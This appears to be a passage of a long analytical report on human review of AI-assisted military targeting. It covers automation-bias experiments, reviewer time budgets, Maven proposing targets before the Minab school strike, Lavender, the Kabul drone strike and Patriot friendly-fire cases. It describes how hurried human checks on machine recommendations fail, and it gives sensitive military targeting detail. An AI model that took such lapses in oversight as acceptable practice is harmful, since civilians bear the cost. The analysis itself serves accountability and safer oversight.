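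An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, about 7 percent, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate. Half of these cases occurred with the countdown and half without it, but the average error was larger under time pressure, at 28 percentage points instead of 19.

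Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far each expert moved towards the machine. If *I* is the expert's initial estimate, *A* the machine's advice and *F* the final answer, then

reliance = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *I*| + |*F* − *A*|).

Reliance measures how far an expert moves from her first estimate toward the machine's, so an expert who first says 20 percent, sees the machine's 40 and settles on 30 has a reliance of 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. More experienced experts relied on the machine less. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence in a machine-assisted answer does not show that she checked it independently.

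The machine still improved the experts' estimates overall. With the countdown, their average error fell from 15.3 percentage points without the machine to 12.2 with it, below the 13.6 they averaged alone with no time limit. On the 25 percent threshold, though, experts corrected 29 wrong answers after seeing the machine's advice but abandoned 38 right ones. Some of those changes might have happened without the advice, because people don't always judge the same image the same way twice, and the study had no second unaided round to measure how often they differ. The difference in the size of the errors is also uncertain, because each group had only 19 cases.

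*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which members of the public chose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through a set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time and otherwise a second-best or wrong one. In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, and some of them had an on-screen clock showing a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle.

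When the AI's advice appeared together with the puzzle, people under no time pressure gave the same answer as the AI in 41 percent of the cases where its advice was wrong or second-best. Under time pressure, the rate was 59 percent. When people had to answer before seeing the advice, the rate rose only from 36 percent without time pressure to 44 percent with it.

The extra reliance did little harm overall. When the AI's advice was shown first, time pressure cut the time people took per puzzle from 76 seconds to 41, and their accuracy score fell from 0.77 to 0.74. The drop was small because they also followed the AI when it was right. Without AI, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.51. A headquarters that looked only at average accuracy would conclude that the machine had largely offset the effect of time pressure, and would miss that people had accepted a larger share of the machine's errors.

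The evidence is not entirely consistent. In a smaller experiment, Swaroop and colleagues tested the same 159 people with and without time pressure. Reliance on poor advice rose from 51 to 56 percent under pressure, but the difference could have been due to chance. People who had worked under time pressure tended to stay fast after it was removed, which may have hidden part of the effect. If staffs behave the same way, they could keep hurrying after the need has passed.

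Swaroop and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered alone and then had a chance to reconsider. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less. One possible explanation for both findings is that hurried people tend to keep the answer already in front of them, whether it is their own or the machine's. The West Point cadets always answered first, so their low error rates may understate the errors people would make with software that shows its detections from the start.

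### When following the machine helps

Time pressure can correct algorithm aversion. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and did at least as well as the aid.

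*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports a similar pattern with a simulated face-recognition system. People followed the system most when they had the least time, which was also when it improved their results most. They did not accept significantly more of its mistakes when they had less time, but the system made so few mistakes that the experiment could easily have missed an increase.

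People in the face-matching experiment never became as accurate as the system working alone. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* also found that people and machine together mostly did worse than the machine alone. These results don't necessarily weaken the case for human review, because a laboratory score usually counts every mistake equally and the person usually has no information beyond what the machine has. A targeting officer may have spoken to someone who knows the town, and rejecting one strike on a crowded building can matter more than many correct approvals.

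The result also depends on who does the reviewing. When Swaroop and colleagues divided their participants by how often they followed poor advice, the more independent half were more accurate with the AI than either unaided people or the AI alone. The other half did not clearly beat both. This is partly true by definition, since people who follow bad advice less often make fewer mistakes. But people's behaviour in the first half of the session predicted their behaviour in the second, and most of the difference in accuracy persisted. Personality questionnaires did little to identify the independent reviewers in advance.

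Haste also makes people overlook things, whether or not a machine misleads them. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4 percent under low time pressure to 83.7 percent under high time pressure. The miss rate rose by 9.4 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 4.0. People were also slightly less accurate with an automated aid than without one. For an officer looking for signs of civilians near a target, a miss is more dangerous than a false alarm.

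Few experiments of this kind involve choosing or attacking targets. In one by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, participants acted as missile strike planners and matched missiles to missions. They used the automation more often when time was short, but their problem-solving strategies did not clearly change.

### How much time each reviewer has

One person reviewing the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran without a break would have had 86 seconds for each. Spending 30 minutes on each would have taken 500 hours, which would require about 21 reviewers on duty at all times, or 63 people in eight-hour shifts. At 5,000 targets a day, the capacity that officials claim for Maven with language models, a single reviewer would have 17 seconds for each, and 30-minute reviews would require about 104 people on duty at all times.

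This is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened in Iran, because planners prepare many targets in advance and the strike count excludes proposals that reviewers rejected.

Still, 86 seconds is longer than the participants had in the aircraft experiments, and it may be enough to compare a vehicle's outline with a reference picture. It is much too short to learn what a building is used for if the answer isn't already in the file. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an advocacy article, proposes a minimum of only five seconds for most lethal decisions, based partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Noticing what is on the road is simpler than checking whether a target file is right.

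The number of mistakes that get past reviewers depends on how many proposals they receive, how many of those are wrong, and how many of the wrong ones they catch. If *n* is the number of proposals, *e* the share that are wrong and *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, then

mistakes that get through = *n* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 targets a day, 5 percent of them are wrong, and careful reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors. Ten wrong targets get through each day. At 5,000 proposals a day, with the same error rate and equally careful reviewers, 50 get through. If the reviewers have to hurry and catch only half the errors, 125 get through. The machine is as accurate as before, and the reviewers catch 125 errors a day instead of 40, so the headquarters may even believe its checks are working better.

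Katrina Manson describes an artillery targeter who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept". This may have been automation bias, or the targeter may have learned from experience that the suggestions were good, and the clicks would look the same either way. GZERO Media gives no figures on how many of the accepted targets were correct. It does report Manson's broader warning that the process has become so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check.

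### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known claim about hurried review concerns Israel's war in Gaza, where the army used Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected fighters. Press reports in 2024, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, claimed that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked before approving a strike. The army denied that a machine chose its targets and said that its analysts had to examine each one independently.

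Kahn and colleagues believe the reports that decisions were made within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they conclude that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required before a strike, as set out in the rules of engagement. They mention this only in a footnote and did not investigate the matter themselves. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without records of how long each review took.

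Officers who approved targets in 20 seconds may have trusted Lavender too much, which would be automation bias. But if commanders had decided that a certain level of confidence was enough, an officer who approved a target at that level was following the rules, however long the review took. Suppose commanders accept a level at which one in ten of the people marked is not a fighter. Among 1,000 people marked, 100 would be wrongly identified, and a reviewer who checked only the scores would approve all 100. Teaching reviewers to be more sceptical would save few of those people unless their orders also gave them the time and authority to look beyond the score.

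## How checking failed before the Minab and Kabul strikes

American forces struck a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 and an aid worker's car in Kabul in 2021, each time believing the target was military. Before the Minab strike, staff relied on an outdated record and didn't establish that the building had become a school. In Kabul, a team watched the car for hours and misread what it saw. People usually propose more time, better data and a second opinion as remedies, and each would have helped more in one case than in the other.

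### An outdated record of a military compound

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers.

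The school stood on land that had been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016, according to The New Arab, a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance. The Los Angeles Times reports that the building work finished in 2017 and describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. These images were commercially available.

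At least one American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to MIDB, the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes MIDB as a product of the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Outdated data was already a problem in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some target data was 10 or 20 years old, and US government auditors pointed out long-standing faults in 2020.

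Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images they used were seven years old. If so, the images dated from about 2019, roughly two years after the wall was finished, and should already have shown a separate site with its own entrance. A closer look at them would then have helped more than newer images. A reviewer who only confirms that a building still stands at the listed coordinates can approve it repeatedly without checking who uses it.

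### From the database to the first day's target list

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the demand left less time to finalise targets. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on their list. The school was entered into Maven with other candidates under its old classification, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day.

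The Decoder reports that Claude, the language model inside Maven at the time, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. But the officials trace the error to a classification that people had entered years earlier and never corrected, and Maven quickly carried that error forward. Nothing in their account suggests that software mistook a picture of a school for one of a barracks.

It is harder to say how much the speed mattered. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Not all of the time saved had been spent verifying what a building was, because the work also includes judging how each target fits the aims of the operation. But someone who assembles a list by hand has to open each entry and may notice an old date or an odd photograph, though whether anyone would have done so in this case is a guess.

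Some staff at Central Command also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on its own. The officials could not explain where that expectation came from. A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company was not responsible for supplying accurate data or spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

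If the officials are right, Minab is a real-world example of an error of omission, a kind of error that military experiments have barely measured. The error is easy to make with Maven's shared map because a target looks the same whether its record is a week or ten years old, unless the display is designed to show the record's age.

### The warnings that staff reportedly ignored

Three unnamed sources in CNN's reporting, relayed by The New Arab, said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings to verify it again, for "expediency." The sources said this directly contributed to the strike. Analysts had been unable to update all the information before the attack began.

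This seems to conflict with the claim that staff were waiting for Maven to warn them. Both can be true if the alerts appeared in a different program, or if the people who dismissed them were not the people who later trusted Maven's list. The New Arab doesn't name the platform, so the question remains open. The answer matters for preventing another such strike. Adding a warning might have saved the school if nobody saw one. But if people saw warnings and dismissed them, they would probably have dismissed another, and the headquarters needed a rule keeping targets with unresolved warnings off the list.

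Such a rule would add work. Suppose 400 of 1,000 proposed targets carry an alert for old data, and each takes 30 minutes to verify again. Verifying them all would take 200 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 25 people. Most of the entries would be correct, since a barracks usually remains a barracks, and staff might soon start to ignore the alert. With a war about to start, they would be strongly tempted to approve the rest without checking them.

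The headquarters could have struck the verified targets first and left the others for the second or third day. A serious argument against delay is that a first strike does the most damage when it hits everything at once, and surviving units can disperse or shoot back. That argument is much stronger for a missile battery than for a building in a compound that had been on file for over a decade. Nobody has publicly explained why this site had to be hit on the first day.

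After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that reviews the underlying intelligence again, looks for anything that would disqualify a target, and flags inconsistencies people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for these, for false alarms, or for errors it missed. The reported catches suggest that at least part of the check was technically possible, though they don't prove that Palantir had failed to deliver something it had promised. To have helped before the strike, the function would also have needed access to the system that held the 2019 remarks. Staff who once expected too much of Maven now have a better reason to rely on it, which may make them less careful about the records the function doesn't reach.

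According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person. This might have worked at Minab, because the school operated openly. But public maps can also be wrong or incomplete, and a building's absence from one isn't evidence that the building is military.

### The reviewers who were not asked

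Central Command could also have asked its civilian-harm team for a review. Such a team maps the civilian surroundings of a target, assesses whether noncombatants are likely to be present, and develops less dangerous ways to strike. This review was never mandatory, but it had become routine in recent years.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of these units before the war. People with direct knowledge told the Los Angeles Times that he cut several teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 staff in all, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials blame both the cuts and a separate decision to exclude the team from planning and operations, so restoring the other nine posts alone would not have been enough.

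The team's size still limited what it could have done. At 20 minutes per target, one person would need about 42 eight-hour days to review 1,000 targets, and ten people would need a little over four. The Los Angeles Times says it is unclear whether the team's checks would have raised questions about the site. But the team would at least have been asking the right questions, because a person mapping the civilian surroundings of a naval base has a reason to look at the soccer pitch next to it, while a targeteer choosing a weapon for the building may not.

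Another check, the intelligence community's vetting of proposed targets, is optional under current American doctrine. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone started this vetting for the targets in Iran. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. If Central Command did carry out the vetting, that is more worrying, because the step meant to catch this error also failed, perhaps because the vetters used the same database.

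Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. That was years before Hegseth's cuts and before Maven became central to American operations. A shortage of people who know how to question a target file would have been a problem whatever software the military used.

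### What the inquiries have established

Much of this account relies on anonymous sources, including CNN's three. The officials who described the expectations of Maven, the shortened list preparation and the role of the civilian-harm team are also anonymous. They were directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation but said they could share only part of it. Officials may have reasons to emphasise budget cuts, old databases or software over decisions made in their own offices, and Palantir has an obvious interest in the software not being blamed.

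The number of articles can also make the evidence look broader than it is. The Los Angeles Times account matches what The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* credits to a Bloomberg News investigation, and Bloomberg had reported the 2019 remarks in June, so these articles may rely on the same few sources. The satellite images are firmer evidence because outsiders can check them. The New York Times separately reported in March that Central Command had built the strike's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relays that report, goes too far in saying that the Pentagon "accepted responsibility," because the United States had still not done so publicly months later.

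In September 2026, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It found no evidence of military use of the school and concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, as the law requires. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts also concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. The missiles had not strayed from the base next door, so a more accurate weapon would have made no difference.

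The mission's central charge is recklessness. It believes the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and attacked anyway, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. President Trump's statement that nobody purposefully attacked a girls' school doesn't contradict this charge, because a person can be reckless without intending the result. The ignored alerts that CNN describes would support the charge if the people responsible for the strike saw them. If staff honestly believed that Maven had checked the data, negligence would be easier to argue than recklessness.

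The mission also found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not adequately verified it, which fits awkwardly with the officials' version. Perhaps the planners had two reasons to strike, and each made the other more convincing. A tip about a commander sounds more plausible if the database lists the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and an old entry looks more current if someone has just reported a commander there. In that case, correcting the database might have made the tip less convincing, but the planners would still have had it.

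The White House and the State Department dismissed the findings, which are not legally binding, and objected to the Human Rights Council itself. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. If so, they had to judge what American staff knew without the government's answers. The Pentagon's investigators have had access to those staff and, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, interviewed service members involved in the attack.

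Their report has been almost complete for months, according to officials, but the Pentagon has not released it. In October, advisers to Hegseth told some staff that they planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), relaying The Atlantic on 22 November, noted that the causes of the strike remained undisclosed. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, according to The Straits Times. The 30 days would not start while the Pentagon says the work is unfinished. Negotiators were still working on the bill in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration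 From NDAA*.

### The Kabul drone strike of August 2021

The civilian-harm teams that Hegseth cut had grown out of a disastrous drone strike in Kabul in 2021. On 26 August that year, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. The military expected another attack within days, and intelligence reports pointed to a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. On 29 August, a drone crew followed a white Corolla for about eight hours and then destroyed it with a missile in a family's courtyard. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

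Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that he had found no violation of the law. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication. The team had started from the belief that this car might be the one in the warning, partly because it had stopped at a building that analysts associated with Islamic State. Ahmadi's ordinary working day then looked like preparation for an attack. He collected colleagues, made several stops, carried a computer bag and loaded heavy containers into the car. The New York Times later used security-camera footage to show that he had filled containers with water.

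Such observations should have counted for little, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there was a 1 percent chance that this car belonged to the attacker. If nine out of ten attackers would load containers, and six out of ten ordinary drivers on such a job would too, seeing the driver load them multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Three independent observations of that strength would raise the probability from 1 percent to about 3 percent. But watchers who ask only whether each act fits an attack will find that every act does, and after eight hours they can feel almost certain.

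Their experience did little to prevent the mistake. Recognising a Corolla from above is easy, but Kahneman and Klein would not expect people to have good intuition for tasks like inferring a driver's purpose. Even the result of the strike misled people at first. Officials took a second explosion as evidence that the car had carried a bomb, and General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, publicly called the strike "righteous." Investigators later thought a gas or fuel tank was a more likely cause. The military admitted its mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times published its evidence.

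Said also found that the drone's video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch. He stressed that the figure was easy to miss in real time and that he had the benefit of hindsight. That is a fair defence of the individual watchers, but it also suggests a weakness in how the team divided its work, since people concentrating on a suspected bomber are poorly placed to search the rest of the picture for children.

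To address this, he recommended having a group in the strike cell, the team that directs such an attack, to challenge the prevailing interpretation. He also called for better information sharing during an operation and for a review of how teams check for civilians before they fire.

### What would have changed each decision

Postponing the Minab strike by a day would have had little effect on the campaign, since the building was not going to move. But the extra day would have helped only if somebody had used it to look for new evidence. The analysts and planners who had approved the building earlier did not correct its entry, though they had years to do so.

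In Kabul, delay was dangerous if the team was right about the car. A bomber who reached the crowded airport could have killed far more people than the strike did, as one had three days earlier. The team already had eight hours of video, and another eight of the same kind might have made it even surer about the car. Two more minutes with someone assigned only to watch the courtyard for people could have been more useful than the whole afternoon of video. Said pointed out that the team was acting against what it thought was an imminent threat, without the days of observation that usually precede a planned strike.

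A better database would have made the most difference at Minab. If the 2019 remarks had reached the main record, the school might never have entered Maven as a naval facility, and the shortage of time on the eve of the war would not have mattered for this building. The benefit is less certain for Kabul. A record of aid organisations' offices could not have shown who was in the courtyard that afternoon, but it could have given the team an innocent explanation for some of Ahmadi's stops, if it was up to date and someone thought to search it.

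A new reviewer might have helped in both cases, depending on what that person saw first. Several people had reviewed the Minab building, but each started from a file that called it military. Someone asked to describe the building from a recent image, without the label, would have had a much better chance of saying "school." A newcomer to the Kabul strike cell who was told "this is the bomber's car" on arrival would have started with the team's theory. The challenger that Said recommended would have had to ask what else the day's observations could mean, and which observation would distinguish an aid worker from an attacker.

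Neither strike is good evidence for replacing software with human judgement, or the reverse. A person spotted the changes at Minab in 2019, but people then left the old label in place for seven years. An ordinary program comparing the 2013 and 2018 images could have flagged the new wall, though a person would still have had to interpret it. In Kabul, the human team made the fatal misinterpretation. Software that marked every person in the video might have drawn attention to the child, but software that scored cars for suspicious behaviour could have reinforced the team's mistake. Both strikes are notorious because they went wrong, so they can't show how often either kind of check succeeds.

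Whoever takes a second look also needs the power to stop or delay the attack. In 2019, the analyst could record a doubt but could not hold back a target that Central Command would choose seven years later. If CNN's sources are right, officials could ignore the alerts before the war and proceed. During the Kabul strike, a challenger who noticed the child would have had about two minutes to persuade the person who could call off the missile.

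## Missile defence, where people have only seconds

Defence against incoming missiles is the strongest case for letting a machine fire without waiting for a person. A missile can arrive before a crew finishes discussing it, a late decision kills people on the defended side, and shooting down a real missile usually kills nobody. The case is much weaker when the object might be an aircraft with people aboard, and in the best-known accidents crews shot down aircraft.

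### A time budget for one missile

Suppose a radar first detects a missile 40 km from a base, flying towards it at 1,000 metres a second. It will arrive in 40 seconds. The radar and its software need 10 seconds to establish a steady track, and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach the missile. That leaves the crew 15 seconds to identify the object and decide whether to fire. If *d* is the distance at detection, *v* the missile's speed, *a* the tracking time and *f* the interceptor's flight time, then

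time to decide = *d*/*v* − *a* − *f*.

Even 15 seconds is a generous estimate, because it assumes that the interceptor meets the missile right above the base. To stop the missile 5 km away, the crew must decide 5 seconds sooner. If they want time for a second interceptor with the same flight time, in case the first one misses, they have no time left to decide. If five missiles arrive together and the crew consider them one by one, they have 3 seconds for each.

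The next table uses the same tracking and flight times with other invented threats.

| Threat | Distance at detection | Speed | Time to arrival | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast missile | 40 km | 1,000 m/s | 40 s | 15 s |
| Fast missile, detected late | 20 km | 1,000 m/s | 20 s | None |
| Cruise missile | 25 km | 250 m/s | 100 s | 75 s |
| Slow drone | 10 km | 50 m/s | 200 s | 175 s |
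| Slow drone, detected late | 1 km | 50 m/s | 20 s | None |

A person has time to approve the shot against a single slow drone if someone detects it early. Detection distance also matters more than quick reactions. If the radar could detect the fast missile at 80 km, the crew would have 55 seconds instead of 15, a far larger gain than any improvement to their screens could bring.

A missile-defence crew usually sees only a symbol with a speed, height and direction, whereas participants in the aircraft experiments had a picture to judge. To check the symbol, the crew needs information from elsewhere. They could ask headquarters whether a friendly aircraft is due, for instance, but fifteen seconds is barely enough time to place the call.

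### From approving each shot to stopping one

The American Patriot system, which defends against aircraft and missiles, has two operating modes. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience in Army air defence, describes them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects, but an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists other systems that can select and attack targets under defined conditions, including the Navy's Aegis and the Phalanx gun, a ship's last defence against missiles.

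When time is this short, the modes differ mainly in what happens if the operator hesitates. In semi-automatic mode the incoming missile gets through, whereas in automatic mode the interceptor launches. Hesitation in automatic mode is therefore most dangerous when the object is a friendly aircraft.

Hawley supports automatic fire against a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive at once and could overwhelm people approving every shot. He objects to where the Army used it. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where misidentifying objects is much more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, which left the Army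 very confident in it.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a reviewer who cannot verify a machine's output delays the decision without making it safer. It recommends either slowing or narrowing the system until reviewers can verify its output, or admitting that the decision is autonomous and designing the controls for that. Slowing down is impossible against a fast missile, so people have to make most of their judgements before the attack.

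### What people can judge beforehand

Commanders can decide in advance where, when and at which types of object a system may fire. They might allow automatic fire only at steeply descending objects that fly faster than any aircraft in the area, and only while a missile warning is in force. They can also forbid automatic fire in corridors reserved for returning aircraft. An enemy who discovers a corridor can send a missile along it, so the staff would have to change the corridors and tell every pilot and battery.

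These decisions should take account of how many friendly aircraft are flying. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US defense secretary, put the ratio at 4,000 to 1. If the software mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a ballistic missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would be friendly aircraft.

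Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that because the coalition "ruled the skies in Iraq," almost any aircraft there had to be American or British. He wanted much tighter rules of engagement if Patriot could not tell aircraft from missiles. A commander could have reached that conclusion days earlier, without a radar screen.

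### The British Tornado, March 2003

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado bomber was returning to its base in Kuwait. An American Patriot crew nearby were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared that indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent the coded signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friend or foe (IFF) and got no reply. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the crew then fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. They killed both men in the Tornado, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

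The symbol was wrong because the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, the criteria covered missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's flight matched them. The aircraft's IFF equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed normal to the crew (FlightGlobal, 2004). The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the newly trained operators were working alone. Investigators called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from the wider network, although people still fired it.

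In the British account, a person followed the rules in approving the shot but did not catch the error. If the software had already counted the missing IFF reply against the Tornado, the crew's own query gave them no new information. A minister's statement in Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, lists the wide criteria, the IFF failure and weak rules of engagement among the contributory factors.

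The crew had more time than the 15 seconds allotted. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) says they had 60 seconds to decide, while The Cove gives three minutes between the aircraft being classified and being destroyed. These are different intervals, so the figures need not conflict. A minute might have been enough to ask whether a British aircraft was returning to base, but only if the crew had a working link to someone who knew.

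### The American F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They had batteries leave the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, according to Hawley. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile, but it found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor hit the jet and killed the pilot.

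US Central Command gave a different version, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. In that version, the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and told its headquarters, which made the same mistake. In both versions, headquarters could have caught the error but didn't. In Hawley's version, the safeguard also backfired, because the extra step turned an order to prepare into an order to fire.

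The Air Force then forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively put them out of action, since there is often no time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is approaching. No more ballistic missiles came, so the new rule harmed nobody.

### What the Defense Science Board and Hawley concluded

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the incoming missiles caused damage or deaths. But Patriot crews also hit two friendly aircraft, so Hawley counts two of 11 engagements as friendly fire.

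The board found three main shortcomings. The IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft shared much less information than people assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone." The operating procedure was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software, an approach that suits a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board recommended safe return corridors and more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

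Hawley also blames the training. Crews practised rote drills until they qualified for duty, and the Army had reduced their training and experience after 1991. This training taught crews automation bias. Hawley argues that a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system," because its members won't know when to step in.

Hawley is less hopeful than the board about what more operator control can achieve. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks it unrealistic to expect people to stay alert through long stretches when nothing happens and then grasp a situation at once. He wants crews to practise on difficult cases until they learn when to trust the system. The Army has since added such incidents to its training and taught crews to question the computer's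 classifications, but he reports that similar errors still occurred in later tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

Hawley relies mostly on his own long experience, and he has some interest in showing that he was right, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. His point about alertness still shows a weakness in the board's remedy. More operator control can help when there is a minute or more to investigate an unclear object. For a fast ballistic missile, better criteria and a second sensor are more promising. Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles would not have saved the F/A-18, because the false track was labelled as a ballistic missile.

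### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

Unlike the Patriot crews, who had trusted a wrong classification, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misread correct data on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, the ship's own tapes show the airliner climbing steadily and sending the same identification code throughout. Data from a second American warship, USS Sides, confirm this.

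The Vincennes crew concluded that the aircraft was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles, which destroyed it 9 miles away. The missiles killed all 290 people on board. Investigators later established that the airliner was flying at 400 to 475 miles an hour, so it would have needed little more than a minute to reach the ship. Waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft had been a fighter.

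Admiral William Crowe, the country's top military officer, said that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to rule out an attack. In other words, the captain wanted proof that the aircraft was harmless and fired when he did not get it. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* adds that the Navy faulted another officer for not adequately verifying what he passed to Rogers. False information about the flight persisted after the shootdown. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first public statement, that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor, with the investigation's finding that it was climbing inside the corridor.

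Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The tapes support only the narrower claim that Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's height, speed and code, from which the crew could have worked out that it was probably an airliner. The crew misread measurements under stress rather than overruling a recommendation.

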